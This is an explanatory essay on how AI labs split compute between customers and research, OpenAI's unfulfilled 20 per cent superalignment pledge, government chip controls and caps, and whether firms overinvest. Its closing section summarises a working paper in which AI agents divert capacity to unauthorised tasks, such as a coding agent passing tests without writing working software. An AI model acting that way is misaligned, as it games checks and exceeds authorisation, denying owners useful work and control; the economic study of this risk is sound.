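The Chinese figures are the most reliable, because both companies published detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI's figures for 2024 come from documents it showed investors that September, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. They also seem to leave out the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in Microsoft products. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's inference figure from press reports of a 40 per cent gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue, assuming that the remaining 60 per cent was the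 cost of serving customers.

Between 2024 and 2025, the share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to R&D fell by about a third, although R&D spending itself rose by roughly 60 per cent. Inference spending more than quadrupled, so most of the new capacity went to customers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts the opposite trend at a leading company, with compute shifting from customers to experiments and automated research. OpenAI's figures don't fit that forecast, but they cover only one company and one early year-on-year change.

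Anthropic's accounts for 2026 don't show how its compute spending was split between serving customers and R&D. The company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, against revenue of just under $17 billion, and Sacra's profile *Anthropic* notes that this total covers more than serving customers. Inference can't still have cost 60 per cent of revenue, because that would be about $10.2 billion, more than the entire total. If it cost 40 per cent, about $3.1 billion was left for R&D and other infrastructure, or 31 per cent of the total. If it cost 30 per cent, about $4.8 billion was left, or 48 per cent, so a ten-point change in the assumed margin increases the remainder by about half.

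### Experiments and final training runs

AI labs use most of their R&D compute for work other than the final training runs of the models they sell. They test ideas on small models, generate artificial training data and train models that they decide not to release.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, roughly 10 per cent of its spending on R&D compute. OpenAI's documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the research figure was only one year's portion of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years, which implies a full research cost of $2 billion. The share for final runs would be 12 per cent if the period was one year and 8 per cent if it was three.

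The cost of the runs themselves is less certain. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive model, Epoch AI assumes 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These assumptions give a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute for the year.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same comparison for the two Chinese companies. They took R&D spending from the companies' listing documents, estimated how many operations each released model needed, and converted those estimates into dollars. Final runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax from October 2024 to September 2025, and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai from July 2024 to June 2025.

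The MiniMax figure is uncertain because one video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40 per cent of the estimated training cost, and its own cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The dates also conflict. Denain and Wu use $141 million for twelve months of R&D compute, while Epoch AI's breakdown gives $142 million for the last nine of those months. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing on R&D compute in late 2024. If the nine-month figure is correct, a full year cost more and the share for final runs was below 22.6 per cent.

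Companies that trail the leaders should need fewer experiments, because they can copy what already works. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, and they consider three companies too few to settle it. Their figures measure spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a long training run does, so the final run's share of the computation is probably higher than its share of the cost.

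Nobody outside the labs knows how the other 80 or 90 per cent divides up. Cunningham and colleagues say one of the biggest gaps in the data is how much R&D spending goes to people, data, chips for experiments and running AI models that help with research. For some labs, even the total computing power is uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from the equivalent of 1.0 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Without the labs' own estimates of what a better model would earn, outsiders also can't tell whether any of these splits is close to the best one.

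### Who sets the split

At Google and Meta, the parent company first decides how many chips go to its AI lab and how many to advertising, video recommendations or, in Google's case, outside customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes business customers' use of Google's own Gemini models. The essay's best guess is that Google DeepMind, counting that Gemini use, uses slightly less than half of the company's total. Outside estimates suggest that Meta split its compute about evenly between leading AI models and recommendation systems in mid-2025. Zuckerberg then promised the company's new AI lab "industry-leading levels of compute".

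SpaceX, by contrast, agreed in 2026 to rent out computing power that its own researchers could have used, although it was also building more. Its lab, SpaceXAI, had the equivalent of about 615,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025. Under the agreement, Anthropic would rent the whole Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year at first. The deal may not have reduced reinvestment across the industry, since Anthropic could use the same chips for its own research.

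Inside OpenAI, managers have set compute budgets every quarter. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that researchers could also request extra chips, called "flex" compute, between budget meetings. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told one team that its requests had been turned down, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who decided. Product teams' role is harder to trace. They bring in the customers whose requests use the chips, which gives them a strong argument for more capacity even if they have no formal say.

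### The 20 per cent pledge

OpenAI had publicly promised computing power for the work of the team that McGrew turned down. In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people and committed "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" to the problem over four years. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, led the team with Jan Leike.

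OpenAI's promise covered only compute it had already secured, so it was smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had permanently set aside for alignment research a fifth of the 0.2 gigawatts it had at the end of 2023, that amount would have been about 7 per cent of its capacity a year later and 2 per cent by the end of 2025.

The half-dozen people who spoke to Kahn said that OpenAI never gave the team anything close to 20 per cent of the July 2023 compute and routinely refused its flex requests. One of them said nobody had explained whether the promise meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the end. A *New Yorker* investigation cited by Tech Brew put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25.

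OpenAI told US senators later that year that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company and that OpenAI was keeping it. The 2023 announcement partly supports the first claim, since it said many teams would contribute. But it also introduced the pledge together with the new team, so readers naturally connected the two. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still make up the difference. To check whether OpenAI is keeping the pledge, outsiders would need to know how much compute it had in July 2023 and how much has since gone to alignment research.

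The pledge gave nobody outside management the right to claim the chips. Sutskever's standing in the company seems to have mattered more than the pledge. Most of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to chips worsened after Sutskever joined the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and that the team then had no one with enough influence to argue for its share. One source said the team had been short of chips from the start.

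### Pressure from customers and rivals

Managers can't always move chips from serving customers to research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and Anthropic may be unable to reassign the chips that do this work. Epoch AI estimates that these chips made up roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. According to Forlini, Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work to different kinds of chips across several suppliers. This software should make it easier to switch the remaining chips between customers and research.

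When demand exceeds capacity, a lab can turn customers away, take chips from research or rent more at short notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 because demand had exceeded its long-term capacity. That was about half of its compute and infrastructure bill for the quarter. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, and Anthropic attributed the fall in its margin mainly to these more expensive chips.

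Anthropic's managers could have avoided some of the extra cost of the purchase by using research chips to serve customers, so they presumably valued the research at more than the short-term price. Technical limits might also explain part of the decision, since a lab can't interrupt a large training run every time demand rises.

A shortage of chips makes research more expensive for every lab. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30 per cent that year. In the 100-unit example, if customers pay 1.3 a unit instead of 1 and the new model takes a year to develop, the best amount of research falls from 41 units to 24. But if the lab expects the higher price to last, it also expects the better model to earn 30 per cent more, so the best split doesn't change. A short surge in demand should therefore take more chips from research than a permanent one.

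Competition makes it risky for a lab to neglect research. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with competitors' in practical use, and also mentions claims that summer demand was seasonally weak. If model quality was the main cause, a lab that moves chips from research to customers can start losing those customers within months. A lab that turns customers away to protect research loses them even sooner.

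So far the fastest-growing labs have eased this conflict by getting more chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two start at 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, which brings their share to about 80 per cent within five years. After that they could no longer grow much by outbidding other users. To speed up its research faster than chip factories could expand, a lab would have to take compute from its own customers.

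## How governments control purchases of computing power

Governments affect how many chips a lab can get and what it pays for them. They can require permission for a purchase, tell companies which chips to buy, change the price, or own part of the buyer or seller. Most of these powers affect only some of the choices that determine reinvestment: whether a lab keeps its income or pays it out, whether it spends that income or holds it as cash, whether it puts the money into AI or something else, and whether it uses its compute for customers or for new models.

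| Power | Example | Choices it reaches | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | US licences for chips bound for China | AI or something else | Buyers who use middlemen, rent abroad or accept weaker chips |
| Direct | Chinese guidance on foreign chips | Customers or new models | Companies with computing power outside China |
| Change the price | US tax deductions for equipment | Spending or holding cash | For a tax, companies that can buy elsewhere |
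| Own | US stake in Intel, Gulf state funds | All four, if the state has enough votes | Companies that can raise money from others |

### American licences for chips bound for China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, reviews applications for the best chips under a "presumption of denial", meaning it normally refuses them. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* introduced case-by-case review for chips below two limits.

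One limit is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800. The other limit is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the H200 has about 4,800. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits.

The seller also has to certify that exports will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. A laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must test samples in the United States. The Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States. If the seller has shipped 600,000 units of a chip for American use, it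 can ship at most 300,000 to China and Macau, however much money buyers there have. The limit stops rising once American customers move on to a newer chip.

From December 2025 to May 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security approved the export of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, three companies that the Pentagon considers to have military links.

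Few of those approvals may have led to deliveries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records are labeled "Approved, not shipped". In its third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. It has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At the start of December 2026, BIS could still license H200 sales to China, but the main seller was no longer shipping the chips there.

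Congress may soon take the decision on better chips away from BIS. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that party leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). BIS made its January change without notice or public comment and could reverse it the same way, whereas a statute would bind the administration until the law expired or Congress changed it.

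### What Beijing lets Chinese companies buy

China's government has probably held back more Nvidia H200 chips than the US government has. About 600,000 were in Hong Kong in early November 2026, pending permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The figure comes from two unnamed people and may be too high, because at $30,000 a chip the stock would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in its latest quarter, although the chips could have arrived over several quarters.

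Chinese officials have told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they may buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200 chips for training, AsiaOne reports. Officials could approve fewer than 200,000 in total. For inference, they want the companies to prioritize Chinese chips, which protects domestic chip makers' sales while allowing better hardware where it helps most. Most of the licensed H200s have to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* in Tom's Hardware.

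This guidance affects whether a company uses its chips to serve customers or to train new models, a choice American licences mostly leave to the buyer. A company that may use its H200s only for training can't switch them to serving customers when demand surges, so it may put more computing power into research than its managers would choose. Officials gave the guidance privately, so outsiders know its terms only from press reports, and a company that dislikes them has no published rule to challenge.

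Chinese buyers have found other sources. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. For these buyers, the controls work like a very high tax, but the extra money goes to middlemen. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) describes one purchase that went through in October.

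ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 cards, weaker chips that American rules allow, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Orders this large suggest that export controls have reduced the computing power Chinese companies get for their money far more than they have reduced the share of income those companies reinvest.

China's commerce ministry also proposed export licensing in October 2026 for 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers running a restricted model on computers abroad, but it exempts technology that is already public and foreigners' access through websites and apps. Exporters have to register in advance until the ministry publishes a final list. A Chinese company could end up needing permission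 from both governments to run a restricted model in a rented foreign data centre.

### Renting chips in a third country

A company can avoid a limit on chip imports by renting chips that stay abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries have needed an American licence to buy advanced chips since November 2023. But a Chinese company could still rent chips in someone else's data centre in Malaysia.

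A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets rentals of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's new name for AI. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, so the Bureau, which grants the licences, did not design the rule.

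Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American rule on remote access to chips. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chills will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, or in other places under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H200s, or roughly $23 million of chips at $30,000 each. Data centres that share work as one system count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a cluster across two buildings. The rule also applies if the owner finds Chinese customers after buying the chips.

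Nvidia had reportedly been using a looser limit, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* puts at 49 per cent of an operator's business. In a data centre with 10,000 H200s, that is 4,900 chips, more than six times the new threshold.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there will pass chips on. Enforcement depends heavily on private companies, because data centres, foreign factories and exporters have to find out who owns their customers. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures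 (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

### Permission to build

American companies rarely need permission to buy chips for use in the United States, but they need land and electricity to run them. Local governments decide on land use, and utilities and state regulators decide on grid connections. In Texas, a 2025 law (Senate Bill 6) requires new customers that need 75 megawatts or more to pay at least $100,000 for a study of their connection, disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state, and accept that the grid operator can cut their power in an emergency. The disclosure rule is a response to companies that reserve power in several places but build in only one of them.

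On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures restricting data centre construction and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Capital B reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Each vote applies to a single community, so developers can look for sites elsewhere, though finding one gets harder as more towns refuse.

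Bills for wider moratoriums would leave fewer places to go:

- **Maine:** In April 2026 the legislature voted to stop new data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill.
- **New York:** A bill from early 2026 would stop the state and its localities from issuing permits for large data centres for at least three years.
- **Congress:** In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of AI data centres nationwide until Congress passes safeguards for safety, jobs and the environment. Their bill would also stop exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar laws. Congress has not passed it.

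Even the national bill would let companies replace old chips with better ones in their existing buildings. A construction moratorium therefore slows the growth of computing power most when buildings and electricity are scarcer than chips.

### Taxes, tariffs and subsidies

American tax law encourages companies to buy equipment, including AI chips. Section 168(k) of the tax code, as amended in July 2025, permanently allows a company to deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment in the year it starts using it, if it acquired the equipment after 19 January 2025.

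Suppose a profitable company buys chips for 100. At the federal tax rate of 21 per cent, full expensing cuts its first-year tax bill by 21. The ordinary five-year schedule would save it 4.2 in the first year and the rest later. If the company discounts the future at 8 per cent a year, the schedule's savings are worth 18.4 in total, so full expensing adds only 2.6 to the value of the purchase. But it also leaves the company with 16.8 more cash in the first year, which could matter a lot if the company already spends all its operating cash flow. A company without taxable profits gets no immediate benefit, but it can rent chips from a profitable owner who passes on part of the saving.

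Chip factories gain more because a newer provision lets companies deduct the cost of a manufacturing building immediately if they start construction before 2029, instead of over the 39 years that are normal for commercial buildings. By the same calculation, this is worth about 14% of the amount spent. A data centre's building doesn't qualify because it isn't used for manufacturing. Over several years, this tax break should increase the supply of chips more than the demand for them.

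More than thirty states exempt some data centre equipment from sales tax. Where the rate is 6 per cent, the exemption is worth over twice as much per chip as federal full expensing in the example. A 1 per cent federal tax on share buybacks slightly raises the cost of returning money to shareholders. The tax came to at most $263 million on Meta's $26.3 billion of buybacks in 2025, which is too little to explain why Meta stopped buying back shares.

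Governments can also use tariffs to raise the price of chips. Under the arrangement for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, the chips passed through the United States on their way so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The US constitution bans taxes on exports, which is probably why the chips were taxed as imports on the way. If Nvidia passed on the whole tariff, a Chinese company could buy 20 per cent fewer chips with the same budget.

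A general tax on compute would have a similar effect only if chip makers produced less in response. Factories that have sold out will usually keep producing even if a worldwide tax takes part of their profit, so buyers would still get the same number of chips. A tax in one country would send some of those chips to other countries.

### States as owners

A state that owns enough of a company can influence every reinvestment choice, including the dividend, but governments have often taken stakes that give them little control. In August 2025 the United States agreed to acquire 9.9 per cent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded the company but not yet paid. According to Intel's announcement, the government gets no seat on the board and will vote with the board on most matters.

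The government can, however, buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its own factory business falls below 51 per cent. If Intel's shares are worth more than $20, that purchase would cost the other owners money. The government has given up most of its say over how Intel invests, but it has made selling the factories more expensive.

Gulf states invest directly in AI. MGX, an investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024, was one of the first four equity investors in OpenAI's Stargate project. It also joined a group that agreed in 2025 to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Qatar's state fund has invested in Anthropic. Saudi Arabia's fund owns Humain, which builds data centres and AI models. These funds have no private shareholders who expect dividends, so they can reinvest for decades, unless their governments need the money when oil revenue falls.

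Humain and the Emirati company G42 need American permission to buy advanced AI chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Washington has also used access to chips to influence where a foreign state reinvests. When it and Abu Dhabi announced a large AI campus in the Emirates earlier that year, the Emirates agreed to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates.

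States can also own the computers. The European Union plans to help fund "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Public bodies could then reserve computing time for universities and small companies, which would otherwise have to outbid the large labs.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, concerns safety practices. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these commitments, which are voluntary, limits how much a company can spend or how many chips it can buy. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest spenders on data centres, are not among the six companies.

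An auditor could affect investment only indirectly. One who found poor controls might persuade a board to delay a model, which could make the next data centre harder to justify.

### Proposals to cap or license computing power

Two reasons to limit compute are safety and the possibility that companies overinvest (see "Whether companies reinvest too much or too little"). A limit needs a condition that triggers it, a body that can refuse purchases, and a way to detect violations.

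The United States has already written one such system into law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, capped most countries' purchases of advanced American chips at 790 million TPP each over three years, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count toward the cap, and operators that met security standards could buy more. Sellers to trusted countries would have had to report orders of 253 million TPP or more, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*. Most of the requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce them, and the November 2026 rule formally removed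 most of the text.

That system did not restrict American companies' domestic purchases. Two proposals would cover everyone. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes limits of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require owners to register even small clusters of chips.

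| Scheme | Trigger | Equivalent in H100s | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule of November 2026 | 12 million TPP serving Chinese companies | About 760 | BIS |
| US framework of January 2025 | 790 million TPP for a country | About 50,000 | BIS |
| Aguirre | 10²⁰ operations a second for a running system | About 100,000 | National governments, under an agreement |
| Scher and colleagues | A cluster above a fixed size | 16 | An international body |

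The registration threshold is set at 16 chips because 16 H100s, running at a realistic 40 per cent of their rated speed, would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. An inspector who knew about every larger cluster could therefore be fairly confident that nobody was breaking the training limit. But a 16-chip cluster costs only about half a million dollars, so universities and ordinary businesses would have to register too.

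A purchase cap limits how much a company can spend on computing power but lets it decide how to use the chips. Under a training cap, the company can keep buying chips and use them to serve customers.

Purchases of computing power are relatively easy to check because a few companies design nearly all advanced AI chips. A regulator could start with their sales records and give each chip an identity number. It could then check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. The signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and their cooling need roughly 140 megawatts of power.

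Checking how chips have been used is harder. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the company would have to show that a permitted training run produced those fingerprints. The sample can be small. If 1 per cent of a company's chips took part in an illegal run and kept evidence of it, inspecting 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The method depends on chips that owners can't tamper with and on a complete register, because inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about.

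### Would companies simply move?

A serious objection to local bans and single-country taxes is that companies can build elsewhere. Chinese companies, for example, turned to foreign data centres when they couldn't import enough chips.

The usual reply is that the rule can apply to chips wherever they are used. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power is unusually easy to regulate because it is physical and its supply chain is highly concentrated. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. The November rule applies this idea by requiring a licence wherever the data centre is. But each new control gives other countries a reason to build their own supply chains, and Beijing's preference for Chinese inference chips is already part of such an effort. American control over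 chips will probably weaken over time, so an international cap may be easier to enforce if governments agree on it early.

### Would better algorithms defeat a cap?

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a fixed cap on purchases of computing power would restrict AI less each year. A model that needs 100,000 H100 chips today would need about 400 after five years. A regulator could lower the cap each year, but it would then have to inspect smaller and smaller buyers.

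Better algorithms do not remove the advantage of having more chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency: more people can afford a given capability, and those with the most compute can reach capabilities that nobody had before. A cap on compute still restrains those who have the most of it.

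A cap would also slow the discovery of better algorithms, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. In the growth model, a worldwide cap on compute would leave little more than the research loop, whose estimated strength of about 0.6 is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. If better AI research tools raised that strength above one, a cap on purchases could no longer prevent such acceleration.

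### Who would control the licensing body?

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A cap on computing power would benefit companies that already own large clusters by keeping out competitors. Those companies also know the most about the technology, so regulators would depend on them for advice.

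The state may also have its own interests in approving or refusing chip sales. Technopolis News reports that Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, brokered the H200 arrangement with President Trump. If all 879,000 approved chips had shipped at $30,000 each, the 25 per cent tariff would have raised about $6.6 billion. A government that earns money from approvals has a reason to grant them, even if its security officials object. A future government could instead refuse chips to a company that criticised it.

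A government could auction permits, so that the public rather than the incumbents collects the value of scarce computing power. A fixed formula, such as the 50 per cent limit on shipments to China, leaves officials less room for favours than case-by-case review. The law could also require the regulator to publish its decisions. In May 2026, according to AsiaOne, Reuters reported that Washington had approved sales of H200 chips to ten Chinese companies. The detailed licence records came out only in November, when a committee chairman used his legal power to release them.

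Supporters of licensing also point out that leaving the decision to companies isn't neutral, because it gives the decision to very few people, and at Meta largely to one. But a licensing body would have authority over every company, so its mistakes and favouritism would be harder to escape than those of a single founder.

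## Whether companies reinvest too much or too little

The *private return* on one more unit of AI capacity is what its owners gain from it. The *social return* is what everyone gains, owners included, minus what anyone loses. A profit-maximising company adds capacity until the private return falls to the cost of the next unit. The company has reinvested too much if the social return is below that cost, and too little if it is above.

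Suppose a unit of capacity costs 10 and its owners expect to earn 12 from it:

| Gain or loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Owners' income | 12 |
| Part of that income taken from rivals | −5 |
| Customers' gain beyond what they pay | +3 |
| Knowledge that other companies pick up free | +4 |
| Expected accident losses for everyone else | −6 |
| Social return | 8 |

The company buys the unit, although society gains only 8 for a cost of 10. If expected accident losses were 1 instead of 6, the social return would be 13, more than the private return, and companies would stop buying too soon. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) points out another loss: people who let AI think for them lose some ability to check its output, and everyone else relies on that ability too.

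Shareholders ask the narrower question of whether the data centres will earn back their cost. If capital costs 8 per cent a year, equipment that lasts five years has to earn about $25 a year, after running costs, for every $100 spent on it. At that rate, the $720 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expected to spend in 2026 would have to earn about $180 billion a year. The true figure is lower because some of the money was for warehouses and for buildings that last for decades. Still, Microsoft's AI business had revenue of only a little over $37 billion a year, before running costs, and Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year, part of which it pays to the same cloud companies. The investment will pay off only if AI revenue keeps growing quickly.

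Shareholders can lose money on an investment that benefits society. Many investors in British railways lost heavily in the late 1840s, but passengers could still use the lines.

### How diversion leads to overinvestment

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, gives a formal reason to expect too much investment. In the model, owners install AI capacity and hand it to an AI agent. The agent splits it between useful work and *diversion*, which means using resources for something the owner did not authorise. A coding agent might, for example, spend its computing time on passing tests without writing software that does what the firm needs. The owner then hires workers, and the firm produces. Finally, with probability q, a disaster hits all firms and destroys part of their output:

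q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

Here X is total diversion and ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. The agent's objective is the firm's expected profit plus a score for the unauthorised task. The owner knows this but can't enforce how the agent uses the capacity. The agent diverts capacity until

m × (profit lost by diverting one more unit) = ψ / (b₀ + b)

where m is the fraction of profit the firm expects to keep after allowing for disasters, and b is the capacity the agent diverts. The right-hand side is the extra score from one more unit. It rises with ψ, the weight on the score, and falls as the agent diverts more.

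Markets restrain diversion. When agents divert more, firms have less useful AI and want fewer workers, so wages fall and the remaining useful AI becomes more profitable at the margin. The risk of disaster encourages diversion. A disaster reduces profit but not the agent's score, so agents that expect one lose less by diverting.

The same economy can therefore settle at very different levels of diversion. In one of Pinter's examples, agents divert about 3 per cent of capacity if they expect others to divert little, and about 87 per cent if they expect others to divert a lot. The chance of disaster is roughly 14 per cent in the first case and 99 per cent in the second.

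When owners decide how much capacity to install, each foresees what its own agent will do but takes wages and the chance of disaster as given, since one firm can't noticeably change either. If all firms expand together, the social return falls below the private return for three reasons:

- **Price effect:** Firms compete for the same workers, so wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. Agents divert more of the new capacity than owners expected. The wage rise itself is no loss to society, because workers receive it.
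- **Incentive effect:** More diversion makes a disaster likelier, which lowers expected profit and encourages agents to divert still more.
- **Direct risk effect:** People are more likely to lose part of what the firms produce.

In Pinter's numerical example, firms install 1 unit of capacity. At that point, the cost and the private benefit of expanding are both 0.200 on the model's scale, while the social benefit is 0.141. Welfare is highest at about 0.86 units.

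A small cut in reinvestment helps only if firms make it together. A firm that cuts alone gives up profit and leaves the chance of disaster almost unchanged. If all firms cut slightly, each gives up capacity that was barely worth buying, and they all gain from the lower risk. "How governments control purchases of computing power" covers the legal means of imposing such a cut.

The result holds only if there is some diversion and the risk feedback is weak enough that an extra unit of expected diversion causes less than one further unit. It still holds if firms hire workers before agents divide the capacity. The price effect then disappears, but both risk effects remain. If owners could prevent diversion altogether, all three effects would disappear and companies would invest the right amount. The model leaves out the knowledge that rivals copy from a company and the customers they lose to it,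 so it can't show whether companies overinvest when those effects are included.

### Why two sectors can reverse the result

Pinter then considers an economy that combines software and consumer devices into a final product. In the numerical example, software agents divert about 61 per cent of their capacity and device agents 0.25 per cent. If device makers add capacity, software becomes scarcer relative to devices and its price rises. Useful work on software then pays better, so software agents divert less.

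In the model, companies build too much software capacity and too little device capacity. One more unit of software capacity raises total diversion by 0.634 units and lowers welfare by 0.066 on the model's scale, while one more unit of device capacity reduces diversion by 0.021 units and raises welfare by 0.011.

Pinter tried 27 combinations of the weights on the agents' scores. Expanding the device sector raised welfare in 25 of them, but reduced total diversion in only 14 of those 25. In the other 11, the gain in production outweighed the extra risk. In the main example, a small charge on software capacity raises welfare, and a charge on device capacity lowers it. An equal charge on both raised welfare in all 27 cases, so a regulator who couldn't tell the sectors apart might still be able to raise welfare.

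The reversal depends on software and devices being hard to substitute for each other. If they are close enough substitutes, adding devices raises the price of software too little to offset higher wages, and the one-sector result holds again.

### Spending on verification

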